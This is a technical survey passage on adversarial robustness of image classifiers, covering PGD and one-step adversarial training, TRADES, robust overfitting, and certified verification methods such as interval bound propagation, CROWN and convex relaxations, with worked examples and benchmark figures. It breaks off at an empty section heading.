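The figures have risen since. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed the 186 robust models on RobustBench in July 2026 to study how much robustness reduces clean accuracy. The models fall into four groups: CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 (98 models), CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 (20), CIFAR-100 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 (38), and ImageNet with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 (30). Average robust accuracy was 53.44% in the first group and 32.12% on CIFAR-100, where the budget is the same but there are 100 classes to confuse instead of 10.

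The leader on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ budget was MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16, a large network with 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy. Out of 100 test images, it misclassifies about 6 without any attack, and AutoAttack makes it misclassify about 18 more. The newest models in the survey date from 2024, so progress on this leaderboard appears to have slowed while robust accuracy is still well below the accuracy ordinary networks reach on unaltered images.

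## Training on worst-case inputs: adversarial training and TRADES

At each step of adversarial training, the developer attacks the current network and then updates its parameters on the altered images. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with FGSM in 2014. Mądry and colleagues replaced FGSM with PGD in 2017, and most later methods are variations on this version.

### The training loop and its cost

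For an ℓ∞ budget ε, k attack steps of size α and a learning rate η, the loop is:

```
for each epoch (one pass through the training images):
    for each batch of images x with labels y:
        δ = random values between −ε and ε
        repeat k times:
            g = gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to δ
            δ = δ + α · sign(g)
            clip δ to [−ε, ε], and x + δ to [0, 1]
        h = gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to θ
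        θ = θ − η · h
```

The last two lines are ordinary training, except that the network's input is x + δ instead of x. Mądry and colleagues used one random start per image because the loop draws a new start for each image every epoch.

Each attack step takes about as much computation as a parameter update, since both need one forward and one backward pass through the network. Training with k attack steps therefore takes about k + 1 times the gradient computation of ordinary training. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) reports that, on one graphics card, an epoch took 105 seconds with seven attack steps, 25 seconds with one, and 13 seconds with a method that needs a single gradient computation per image. These timings closely match the predicted ratio of 8 to 2 to 1.

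### Danskin's theorem

The quantity to reduce is the worst-case loss φ(θ) = max over δ in Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y). The worst δ depends on θ, yet the loop treats it as a constant when it computes h. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, says when this is allowed. Suppose that Δ is closed and bounded, that L is differentiable in θ for every δ, and that this gradient varies continuously with θ and δ. If a single δ* attains the maximum, then

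∇φ(θ) = ∇θ L(θ, x + δ*, y)

A small change in θ shifts the worst δ slightly. When the worst δ is inside the ball, the loss is flat in δ at that point, so the shift has no first-order effect on the loss.

For the loss θδ − δ²/2, with δ between −1 and 1, the worst δ at θ = 0.4 is 0.4. The worst-case loss is θ²/2, which has slope 0.4 there. Differentiating the original loss with respect to θ while holding δ at 0.4 gives the same slope. If the search stops at δ = −0.1 instead, the computed slope is −0.1, so the update increases θ and raises the worst-case loss.

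PGD finds local maxima and may miss the global one. Mądry and colleagues therefore applied the theorem to a smaller set, the part of the ball in which the local maximum is the highest point. An update then makes progress against an attacker confined to that part, but may not help against a worse input elsewhere in the ball. They also noted that the gradients of common network units jump at certain points, but argued that training almost never lands exactly on one.

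When several perturbations tie for the worst, a step against the loss gradient at one of them can raise the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues stated as a corollary of the theorem that such a step lowers it at any maximiser, which is false in general. Suppose two perturbations give the losses θ₁ + 2θ₂ and θ₁ − 2θ₂, so that the worst-case loss is θ₁ + 2|θ₂|. They tie at θ₂ = 0. A small step t against the first one's gradient then lowers θ₁ by t and θ₂ by 2t, so the worst-case loss rises by 3t. The proof in their appendix shows only that the worst-case loss rises along the gradient, which doesn't imply that it falls in the opposite direction.

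The case for PGD training is therefore mostly empirical. In Mądry and colleagues' runs, the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily, and the trained networks withstood attacks not used in training.

### The 2017 results and network size

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained an ordinary residual network and a version with layers ten times as wide, each in three ways. All the attacks had a budget of 8/255.

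| Network and training | Clean accuracy | Under FGSM | Under PGD (20 steps) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple, unaltered images | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Simple, FGSM images | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| Simple, PGD images | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| Wide, unaltered images | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Wide, FGSM images | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Wide, PGD images | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

Widening the PGD-trained network raised its accuracy by 7.9 percentage points on clean images and by 2.1 points under attack. Mądry and colleagues gave a geometric explanation for why robust networks need to be larger. A simple boundary may separate the training points of two classes, but a boundary that also avoids the box around every point has to bend much more.

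The effect was starker on MNIST at ε = 0.3, where they started with a tiny network and kept doubling its size. The smallest networks could learn to classify unaltered digits, but with PGD training they gave every digit the same label. The full-sized network reached 98.8% accuracy on unaltered digits and, as reported earlier, 89.3% under the strongest PGD attack.

The first layer of that network had 32 filters but used only three, each with a single non-zero weight, so it did little more than compare each pixel with a threshold. This removes any perturbation that leaves a pixel below the threshold. Thresholding suits MNIST, where pixels are nearly black or white, which may explain why such high accuracy at a large ε did not carry over to photographs. When Mądry and colleagues built similar features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test image.

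### One-step training and catastrophic overfitting

Training on FGSM images requires only two gradient computations per image instead of eight, but the FGSM-trained networks in the table above have 0.0% accuracy under PGD. They also do better on FGSM images than on clean ones. They learned to recognise the narrow set of images that FGSM produces.

Wong and colleagues found that a random start largely fixes this. They draw δ at random from the ball, take one sign step of 1.25ε, and clip the result to the ball. On CIFAR-10, a network trained this way had 83.81% clean accuracy and 46.06% accuracy under PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts. They also tested small MNIST networks with an exact verification method, which computes true worst-case accuracy. At ε = 0.1, worst-case accuracy was 96.8% after one-step training and 96.7% after PGD training, so one-step training did make these small networks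 robust at that ε.

According to the abstract, the method is as effective as PGD training, but in the paper's CIFAR-10 results, seven-step PGD training with the same speed-ups did slightly better, reaching 50.69%. The speed-ups were a learning rate that rises and then falls, and lower-precision arithmetic. With them, one-step training took 6 minutes to reach 45% robust accuracy, and PGD training took 17. Mądry and colleagues' original code took about 83 hours on the same hardware, with a different network. Most of the reduction in training time therefore came from faster training in general, and less than a factor of three came from the one-step attack.

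One-step training can still fail with a random start. Wong and colleagues observed that PGD accuracy could suddenly drop to zero during training, even on the training images, and named this catastrophic overfitting. FGSM accuracy stays high, so a developer who monitors only that won't notice. Regularly testing a small batch of training images with PGD reveals the collapse, and restoring the parameters from just before it saves part of the robustness. For one failed run, this recovered 38.86%.

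Wong and colleagues thought that the random start helps because training then covers the whole ball and not only its corners. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) argued that it helps because it makes the average perturbation shorter, and the linear approximation behind FGSM is more accurate over short distances. The lengths below follow from the geometry of the step, with plain FGSM as 100%, and the accuracies are Wong and colleagues'.

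| Start | Step size | Typical length of δ | Accuracy under PGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original image | ε | 100% | 0.00% |
| Random | ε | 82% | 44.01% |
| Random | 1.25ε | 89% | 46.06% |
| Random | 2ε | 100% | 0.00% |

With a step of 2ε, every value ends at +ε or −ε wherever it started, and training collapses despite the random start. Both explanations fit this result, because the perturbations are long and also confined to the corners. To separate the two, *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* made the examples in PGD training less diverse. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for standard PGD training, so diversity doesn't seem to be what matters.

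The collapse returns at a larger ε, as expected if perturbation length is the problem. In the thesis *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (Lin, 2025), one-step training with a random start collapsed in the ninth epoch at ε = 16/255. The collapse also returns with longer training. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that the random start only postpones it on CIFAR-10, from about epoch 20 to epoch 70.

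Several remedies keep the single step.

- **Repair.** *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) switched to PGD for a few batches whenever the collapse occurred. Even plain FGSM training then ended with a robust network, after several collapses and recoveries.
- **GradAlign** adds a penalty that keeps the loss gradients at the clean and the altered image similar, so that one step remains a good guide to the rest of the ball.
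- **N-FGSM**, from *Make Some Noise* (2022), treats the noise as data augmentation. It adds random noise from a ball that may be larger than the budget, computes the sign step at the noisy image, and does not clip the result back to the budget. The network therefore trains on somewhat larger perturbations than it will face, at no extra cost.
- **Better starting points.** *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) lists methods that learn where to start the step, or that reuse perturbations from earlier epochs.

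More recently, Lin looked for the cause in the training images. Shortly before a collapse, the attack step, which is meant to raise the loss, begins to produce images that don't mislead the network. Training on these images distorts the decision boundary, which leads to more of them. Lin found that suppressing them prevents the collapse. Another of Lin's methods perturbs the network's weights during training to break up shortcuts that seem robust to single-step attacks but fail against multi-step ones.

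One-step training suits quick experiments with small ε. It is a poor choice when ε is large or training is long, unless the developer adds one of these remedies and tests with PGD throughout training.

### TRADES

PGD training uses only altered images, so developers can't directly control how much clean accuracy they give up. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) introduced TRADES, a method designed to give them that control.

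They start with two labels, +1 and −1, and a score f(x) whose sign is the prediction. An attacker can cause an error on an image for one of two reasons. Either the classifier is already wrong on the unaltered image, or it is right but some allowed perturbation changes the sign of the score. No image falls under both, so

robust error = natural error + boundary error

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues' wide network had a natural error of 12.7% and a boundary error of 41.5% under 20-step PGD, for a total of 54.2%. Most of its failures were on images that it classified correctly before the attack but that lay too close to a decision boundary.

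Both terms count mistakes, and a count has no useful gradient. The usual loss on clean images can stand in for the natural error. For the boundary error, Zhang and colleagues used the product f(x)·f(x + δ), which is negative exactly when the perturbation changes the prediction. Take a decreasing function ϕ that is never negative and is at least 1 at zero, such as log₂(1 + exp(−a)). Then ϕ is at least 1 whenever the prediction changes, and for any λ > 0

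boundary error ≤ E[ max over δ in Δ of ϕ( f(x)·f(x + δ) / λ ) ]

The term on the right does not include the correct label y, so it penalizes only changes in the prediction across the ball, whether or not the prediction is correct.

Zhang and colleagues proved that the bound built from these two parts is tight, meaning no better one holds for every data distribution. For practical training, they dropped a transformation of the clean loss that the theorem requires and extended the formula to many classes. The theorem motivates the training loss but doesn't guarantee anything about a particular network trained with it.

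With p(x) for the list of probabilities that the network gives to the labels, the form in common use is

min over θ of E[ CE(p(x), y) + β · max over δ in Δ of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) ) ]

CE is the cross-entropy loss, and β replaces 1/λ. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two lists of probabilities agree and grows the more they differ. Zhang and colleagues wrote the second term as a cross-entropy between the two predictions, which equals the KL divergence plus a quantity that doesn't depend on δ, so the worst δ is the same in both forms.

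Suppose a network with two possible labels gives the right one a probability of 0.9 on a clean image and 0.6 on the worst perturbed version. The clean loss is 0.105, and the divergence between the two predictions is 0.226. TRADES adds β times the divergence to the clean loss, so the total is 0.33 with β = 1 and 1.46 with β = 6, where nearly all of it comes from the divergence. Plain PGD training would use only the loss on the perturbed image, which is 0.51.

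The training loop changes very little. PGD now searches for the δ with the largest divergence, starting from the image plus a tiny amount of random noise. The noise is necessary because the divergence is at its minimum at the unaltered image, so the gradient there is zero.

A network can make the second term zero by giving every image the same prediction, so a very large β pushes it towards that useless solution. A β near zero gives ordinary training. Zhang and colleagues tested values between these extremes on CIFAR-10, using an 18-layer residual network (ResNet-18), a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255) and 20-step PGD.

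| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

The trade-off gets worse as β rises. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 adds 18 points of robust accuracy and loses about 4 points of clean accuracy, while raising it from 3 to 5 adds 1 point of robust accuracy and loses 2 points of clean accuracy. On a larger network, β = 1 gave 88.64% clean and 49.14% robust accuracy, and β = 6 gave 84.92% and 56.61%. Mądry and colleagues' network reached 87.30% clean and 47.04% robust accuracy in the same comparison, so TRADES looked like a large advance.

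### Robust overfitting and early stopping

Much of that advance depended on when training stopped. Ordinary networks usually keep improving on test images, or at least don't get worse, when trained for a long time. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that adversarially trained networks do get worse. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, robust test accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while the loss on the training images kept improving. On ImageNet with ε = 4/255, robust test accuracy fell from 37.3% to 14.5%.

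They called this robust overfitting. It is gradual, unlike the sudden collapse of one-step training, and it also affects PGD training and TRADES. When Rice and colleagues ran the public TRADES code to completion, robust accuracy fell from a peak of 55.9% to 49.4%. The published TRADES figure came from an early checkpoint (a saved copy of the parameters), whereas PGD training normally used the final one.

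With early stopping for both, the difference disappeared. Plain PGD training reached 57.7% accuracy under the attack that Zhang and colleagues had used, compared with their 56.6% for TRADES. Choosing the best checkpoint by its test accuracy is slightly unfair because the test images then influence the model, but Rice and colleagues showed that it hardly matters. When they used 1,000 held-out training images to decide when to stop training a smaller network, it reached 53.1% instead of 53.3%.

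They also looked for a better remedy, mostly without success. Cutout, which hides a patch of each training image, ended at 51.2% robust accuracy, and mixup, which blends pairs of images, ended at 50.9%. Wider networks had higher robust accuracy throughout, but still lost much of it when training went on too long.

After this result, higher robust accuracy is no longer a good reason to choose TRADES over plain PGD training. TRADES is the better choice when a developer needs a particular level of clean accuracy, because β adjusts it directly. It is also better when the developer has many unlabeled images, because the second term doesn't need labels. Otherwise, PGD training with early stopping is simpler and does about as well. A comparison between two methods means little unless both used the same stopping rule.

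### More images

Robust overfitting suggests that the training set is too small for the task. Rice and colleagues cite a 2018 argument by Schmidt and others that robust learning needs more data than ordinary learning.

Suppose each image has 10,000 values. Each value averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with random noise of standard deviation 5. The classifier computes a weighted sum of the values. Its weights are the average of the training images, with the signs of the second class reversed. After training on a single image, it classifies nearly every new image correctly, because the noise mostly cancels over so many values. The typical score is 10,000, with a spread of about 2,500.

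An attacker who changes each value by 0.5 lowers the score by 0.5 times the sum of the absolute weights, which is about 20,000 here because the noise has made most of the weights too large. The attack therefore succeeds on almost every image, even though one training image was enough for clean accuracy. With 25 training images, the noise in the weights is one-fifth as large, so the attack lowers the score by only about 5,800 and changes almost no predictions.

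Labelled photographs are expensive, so Carmon and others (2019) had an ordinary classifier label a large collection of unlabelled images, then used these images in robust training. Rice and colleagues tested this approach with 500,000 such images, ten times the size of the CIFAR-10 training set. Combined with early stopping, it raised robust accuracy from 53.3% to 59.8%, the only clear improvement over early stopping that they found. Without early stopping, robust accuracy fluctuated widely and averaged 52.9%.

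More recent work generates the training images with diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures and can then turn pure noise into new ones. A developer can make as many images as the computing budget allows. Wang and colleagues reported in 2023 that better diffusion models improve adversarial training further. According to a literature review in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025), high-quality synthetic images make adversarial training more efficient, while poor ones limit the benefit of adding more.

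### Scaling laws and the best recent results

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts performance from the size of the network and the amount of data. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted such laws for CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), using large networks and large synthetic datasets. According to Zimmerli and colleagues' summary, robust accuracy grows with network size and data but levels off near 90%. This is partly because some altered images no longer show their original class clearly, and people misclassify them too.

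The 90% figure is a projection far above the RobustBench leader's 75.28%, so it could be wrong. If it is right, part of the remaining error comes from the threat model, because a budget of 8/255 allows some changes that alter the correct answer. The robust objective assumes such changes cannot happen.

Zimmerli and colleagues also fitted scaling laws, but for a very different attacker. They tested 36 models, most of them without adversarial training, on visible changes such as geometric masks, added objects and changes of style. A tenfold increase in training data was associated with an attack success rate about 3 points lower, and a tenfold increase in model size with a rate about 13 points lower. The larger models also tended to have more data, so the effect of data alone is uncertain. Some models trained on carefully selected images did better than others trained on far more data. These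 results provide little evidence about robustness to attacks within norm balls, but they also suggest that adding images without regard to quality is inefficient.

Recent work has often tried to improve small networks with little overhead. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds a small module that rescales signals inside the network, and compares it with earlier modules on a ResNet-18 with PGD training. On CIFAR-10, the plain network had 85.04% clean accuracy and 44.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. With the new module, clean accuracy fell to 84.37% and accuracy under AutoAttack rose to 47.28%, about one point above the best earlier module.

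Under 20-step PGD, the same module appears to raise accuracy much more, from 49.12% to 58.66%. PGD therefore overestimates the modified network's accuracy by 11 points, compared with 5 for the plain network. Two older modules, from 2021, raised accuracy under PGD but lowered it under AutoAttack. The newer module's 3-point gain under AutoAttack is more credible than its gain under PGD, but it is small compared with the 31-point gap between the plain ResNet-18 and the much larger model that leads RobustBench.

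## Proving robustness with convex relaxations and interval bounds

PGD can miss an adversarial example even on a small network. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows an MNIST eight that a small network still classified correctly after 200 PGD steps from each of ten random starts at ε = 0.1. An exhaustive search of the same ball found a perturbation that the network classified as a two. Guaranteeing robustness therefore requires a proof that covers every perturbation in the ball.

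### The verification problem

A classifier's margin on an image is the score of the right label minus the highest score among the wrong ones. It is positive when the classifier is right. The verification problem is to decide whether

min over δ in Δ of margin(x + δ) > 0

A verifier tries to prove a lower bound on this minimum. If the bound is above zero, the image counts towards certified accuracy. If it is below zero, the classifier may or may not be robust on that image.

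Most networks in this work use rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each unit computes a weighted sum z and outputs max(0, z), so it is either off, with output zero, or on, with output z. If we knew which units were on, the network would be a linear function, and finding its lowest margin would be easy. Some units stay on, or stay off, for every perturbation in the ball. The others are unstable, and n unstable units can have up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units.

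Exact robustness verification is NP-complete, and every known exact method takes exponential time in the worst case. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) note in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that Reluplex, an early exact solver, could take several hours to find the smallest adversarial change to one input of a network with 300 units and only five input variables. Later solvers use mixed-integer programming, which handles on-off choices directly, and can verify medium-sized networks, but their running time depends heavily on how the network was trained.

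A verifier can instead use a relaxation, which replaces the set of values the units can take with a larger set that is easier to search. If the margin is positive everywhere in the larger set, it is positive for every allowed perturbation. But the larger set also contains combinations of values that no input produces, and a negative margin at one of these makes the proof fail even if the network is robust.

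### Interval bounds

Take a network with two inputs, x and y, each between −1 and 1, and two ReLUs:

f = ReLU(x + y) + ReLU(x − y)

When both units are on, f = 2x, and when only one is on, f is x + y or x − y. All of these are at most 2, so the true maximum of f is 2. If a classifier's margin is 2.5 − f, its lowest value is 0.5, so the classifier is robust.

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the simplest way to bound f. It computes a lower and an upper limit for every unit, one layer at a time. If the inputs to a layer have midpoints μ and half-widths r, its weighted sums have

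midpoints Wμ + b and half-widths |W|r

where W holds the weights, b holds the constants that the layer adds, and |W| is W without its minus signs. A ReLU is then applied to both ends of each interval. The whole calculation costs about as much as running the network twice.

In the example, x + y and x − y both lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU output lies between 0 and 2, and IBP gives f ≤ 4. This bound is too high because x + y reaches 2 only when y = 1 and x − y reaches 2 only when y = −1, but IBP treats the two as independent. According to *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026), such errors grow from layer to layer because each layer starts from intervals that are already too wide.

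### The triangle relaxation

A tighter method keeps track of how each unit's output depends on its input. Suppose that the input z of an unstable unit lies between l and u, with l below zero and u above it. The graph of the ReLU over this range has a bend at zero. The smallest convex shape that contains the graph is a triangle, and the output h satisfies

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, and h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

In the example, l = −2 and u = 2, so each output is at most z/2 + 1. Adding the two gives

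f ≤ (x + y)/2 + 1 + (x − y)/2 + 1 = x + 2 ≤ 3

This bound is lower than the interval bound because the y terms cancel. It is still too high. At x = 1 and y = 0, each unit receives 1 and outputs 1, but the triangle allows an output of 1.5.

Certificates are conservative, meaning they can fail for a classifier that is robust. For example, the classifier with margin 2.5 − f is robust, but IBP gives a lower bound of −1.5 on the margin and the triangle relaxation gives −0.5, so neither method can certify it.

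### Wong and Kolter's dual bound

The triangles and weighted sums form a linear program, which standard software can solve. But the program has at least one variable for every unit, and the verifier must solve a separate program for each wrong label of each image. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) presents a way to avoid solving these programs.

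Every linear program has a dual, a second problem in which any permitted solution, even a poor one, gives a valid bound on the first. Wong and Kolter showed that the dual here has the form of a neural network run backwards, almost the same as the backward pass that computes gradients. Units that are always on pass a coefficient back unchanged, and units that are always off pass back zero. Unstable units multiply it by u/(u − l). (The dual allows other multipliers for coefficients of one sign, but Wong and Kolter fixed this choice.)

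In the example, the pass starts with a coefficient of 1 on each ReLU output. Both units are unstable and u/(u − l) is 1/2, so both coefficients become 1/2. Going back through the weights gives coefficients of 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 for x and 1/2 − 1/2 = 0 for y. The inputs can move by at most 1, so they contribute 1 × (1 + 0) = 1. The slack in each triangle adds another 1, so the bound is 3, the same as from the linear program. The input contribution has the form ε‖w‖₁, like the penalty in the exact worst-case loss for logistic regression.

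The verifier also needs l and u for every hidden unit. Wong and Kolter compute these with the same method, one layer at a time, which takes a pass for every input dimension and every unstable unit. This step takes most of the computation, and they considered it completely infeasible for ImageNet-sized images.

### CROWN

CROWN, another method from 2018, also replaces each ReLU with one straight line above it and one below, but it can choose the lower line's slope separately for each unit to fit the ReLU more closely. Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound on an unstable ReLU. Wong and Kolter gave the lower line the same slope as the upper line. For a unit with l = −1 and u = 3, that slope is 0.75, and the area between the lower line and the ReLU is 1.5. With α = 1, the area is only 0.5. Salman and colleagues report that CROWN verifies more than methods that use parallel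 lines.

*The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) describes a current implementation that first runs IBP to identify unstable units, then tightens their bounds with backward passes that start at intermediate layers. A final pass starts at the output and substitutes the linear bounds of each layer into those of the next until only the inputs remain. CROWN-IBP, a variant that needs less computation, skips the intermediate tightening step.

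CROWN usually gives much tighter bounds than IBP, but *Direct Interval Propagation Methods using Neural-Network Surrogates for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that a standard implementation of CROWN needed substantially more memory. In the example, CROWN doesn't improve on the triangle relaxation. The margin falls when the ReLU outputs rise, so only the upper lines matter, and both methods use the same ones.

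### The semidefinite relaxation

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang took a different approach in 2018, which Salman and colleagues outline. It replaces the equation h = max(0, z) with the equivalent constraints h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h² = hz. Verification then becomes a problem with quadratic constraints, which can be relaxed to a semidefinite program.

One way to picture the relaxation is to replace each variable, and the number 1, with a vector. Products of variables become dot products, and a variable's value is the dot product of its vector with the vector for 1. The original problem is the special case in which all the vectors lie on one line, so the relaxed problem still covers every allowed input and its bound holds for all of them.

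In the example, f is highest when x and y are perpendicular unit vectors and x points the same way as the vector for 1. Each ReLU output can then reach (1 + √2)/2, so f ≤ 1 + √2, or about 2.41. The margin is at least 0.09, so the classifier is certified.

The semidefinite relaxation does better here because it relates the layer's two units to each other. Salman and colleagues note that it isn't always tighter than the triangle relaxation, for instance when a layer has only one unit, and they saw no clear way to extend it beyond ReLUs. The three researchers who proposed the semidefinite relaxation also trained networks with a semidefinite bound, but only networks with two fully connected layers. According to Wong and Kolter, that work guaranteed 65% accuracy on MNIST, while their own method guaranteed 94.18% on a deeper network.

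### Branch-and-bound

A verifier can also split the problem into cases and bound each one. In the example, it might first split on the sign of x + y.

1. If x + y is negative, the first unit is off. The triangle for the second unit gives f ≤ (x − y)/2 + 1 ≤ 2, so the margin is at least 0.5 and this case needs no further work.
2. If x + y is zero or more, the first unit outputs exactly x + y. The triangle for the second unit still allows f = 3 at x = y = 1, so the verifier splits this case on the sign of x − y.
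3. With the second unit on, f = 2x. With it off, f = x + y. Both are at most 2, and the proof is complete.

Branch-and-bound splits the verification problem into cases and bounds each one. With enough splits it always finds the exact answer, though the number of cases can grow exponentially. Good bounds reduce the work by settling many cases early. The widely used verifier α,β-CROWN combines branch-and-bound with CROWN's linear bounds.

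Verification still takes a lot of computation. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) spent 1,585 hours verifying the CIFAR-10 networks they had trained with a single method at ε = 2/255, even though they limited α,β-CROWN to 1,000 seconds per image. Reducing the limit to 100 seconds cut the total to 227 hours and did not change their comparison of the networks.

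### The convex barrier

Researchers spent several years making relaxations faster and tighter, but Salman and colleagues proved a limit on how tight the bounds can get when a method relaxes each ReLU separately. The triangle is the tightest convex relaxation of a single ReLU on a given interval. A large family of verifiers, including CROWN and Wong and Kolter's method, can't give a better bound than the linear program that uses a triangle for every unstable unit. Methods that start from the dual of the original, unrelaxed problem have the same limit.

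To find out whether the limit matters in practice, they solved the linear programs exactly, including those for the bounds l and u of every hidden unit. This took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. The table gives some of their results, restated as accuracies, for an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 units. The exact solver had one hour per image, and where it ran out of time, the table gives a range that contains the true worst-case accuracy.

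| Training | ε | Accuracy under PGD | Worst-case accuracy (exact solver) | Certified by the best triangle bound | Certified by Wong and Kolter's bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 79.63% | 51.33% to 79.57% | 34.30% | 24.15% |
| PGD training | 0.1 | 84.14% | 65.63% to 83.75% | 38.41% | 28.66% |
| Training on Wong and Kolter's bound | 0.1 | 86.61% | 85.55% | 82.76% | 81.68% |

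For the PGD-trained network, the exact solver proved at least 65.63% of the images safe, but the best possible triangle bound certified only 38.41%. So for more than a quarter of the test images, as in the worked example, the network is robust but the relaxation can't prove it. The best possible triangle bound certified about 10 percentage points more than Wong and Kolter's bound, which takes much less computation.

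Salman and colleagues also compared the largest ε that each method could certify for an image with the smallest ε at which PGD found an adversarial example. For MNIST networks without certified training, the certified value was 1.5 to 5 times smaller. They tested only ten images per dataset in this comparison, and part of the gap may come from PGD missing smaller perturbations.

The barrier applies only to methods that relax each ReLU separately, so the semidefinite relaxation and branch-and-bound can get past it. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) introduced another way past it, relaxing the weighted sum and the ReLU together. In the example, x is at most 1, so ReLU(x + y) ≤ 1 + y and ReLU(x − y) ≤ 1 − y. Adding these gives f ≤ 2, the true maximum, without any splitting. In the paper's experiments, a fast verifier built on such inequalities outperformed the strongest method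 limited by the barrier.

### Training on the bound

The last row of the table suggests another way around the barrier. If the developer trains the network to have a tight bound, even a simple verifier can certify most of the network's actual robustness. Certified training does this by replacing the worst-case loss with an upper limit computed from the bound. Unlike the loss in PGD training, this limit is never lower than the true worst-case loss.

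Wong and Kolter trained a convolutional network this way on MNIST with ε = 0.1. It had 98.20% clean accuracy, 95.89% accuracy under PGD and 94.18% certified accuracy, so 1.7% of the test images withstood PGD but could not be certified. The same architecture with ordinary training had 98.93% clean accuracy and 18.32% under PGD, and the bound certified none of its images. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, certified training lowered clean accuracy from 90.64% to 78.27%. Training the MNIST network took five hours and used between 100 and 1,000 times the computation of ordinary training.

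Gowal and colleagues used IBP instead, which is much cheaper. They take the lowest score that the intervals allow for the right label and the highest they allow for each wrong label, and compute the usual cross-entropy from these worst-case scores. The training loss is

κ · (loss on the clean scores) + (1 − κ) · (loss on the worst-case scores)

Suppose there are two labels. The right one has a clean score of 2 and an interval from 1 to 3, and the wrong one has a clean score of 1 and an interval from 0 to 2. The clean loss is log(1 + e⁻¹), or 0.31. The worst-case scores are 1 for the right label and 2 for the wrong one, which gives a loss of log(1 + e), or 1.31. With κ = 1/2, the total is 0.81.

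They also bound the difference between two scores directly instead of bounding each score first, which avoids an unnecessary source of error. Suppose a hidden unit h lies between 0 and 1, the right label scores 2h + 1, and the wrong label scores 2h. Bounding the scores separately gives intervals of 1 to 3 and 0 to 2, which would allow a margin as low as −1, even though the actual difference is 1 for every value of h.

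The training schedule also matters. In an untrained network, the intervals widen so much from layer to layer that the worst-case loss provides little useful training signal, and Gowal and colleagues found that plain IBP training was unstable. They therefore start with ε = 0 and κ = 1, which is ordinary training, then slowly raise ε to its target and lower κ to 1/2. Raising ε somewhat beyond the budget used in testing often helps too.

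On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, this raised the best certified accuracy of a single network from 21.78% to 32.04%. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, it rose from 80.68% to 91.95%. Gowal and colleagues also trained a network on ImageNet images downscaled to 64 × 64 pixels, at ε = 1/255. Its certified accuracy was only 6.13%, though always guessing the same one of the 1,000 classes would get 0.1%.

These figures come from an exact solver, not from IBP. This makes the comparison fairer, because a network trained on one bound is often easy to verify only with that bound.

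### Why the loosest bound trains best

IBP gave the worst bound in the example, yet training on it usually produces better certified accuracy than training on tighter relaxations. Gowal and colleagues attribute this to the network adapting to the bound. IBP is loose when the same input pushes two units in opposite directions, as y does in the example. ReLU(2x) also has a maximum of 2 on the same inputs, but IBP gives exactly 2 for it. Training on the IBP loss favours weights like those in ReLU(2x). A tighter relaxation penalises weights like those in the example less, so training on it does less to make the network easy to verify.

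Tighter bounds can also be harder to optimise. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, cite work by Jovanović and others who attribute the problem to discontinuities in the training loss. CROWN's choice of slope can create these. Suppose CROWN uses the slope that leaves the smallest area, and a unit has l = −1 and u just below 1. The slope is then α = 0, and the lower line stays at 0. If a small weight change moves u just above 1, the slope becomes α = 1, and the lower line suddenly reaches down to −1. IBP's bounds have no such jumps.

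IBP's speed probably contributed to the early results as well, since it left Gowal and colleagues time to train larger networks and try more settings. A serious disadvantage of IBP is that forcing a network to have narrow intervals restricts what it can learn, which lowers its clean accuracy.

### Mixing the attack with the bound

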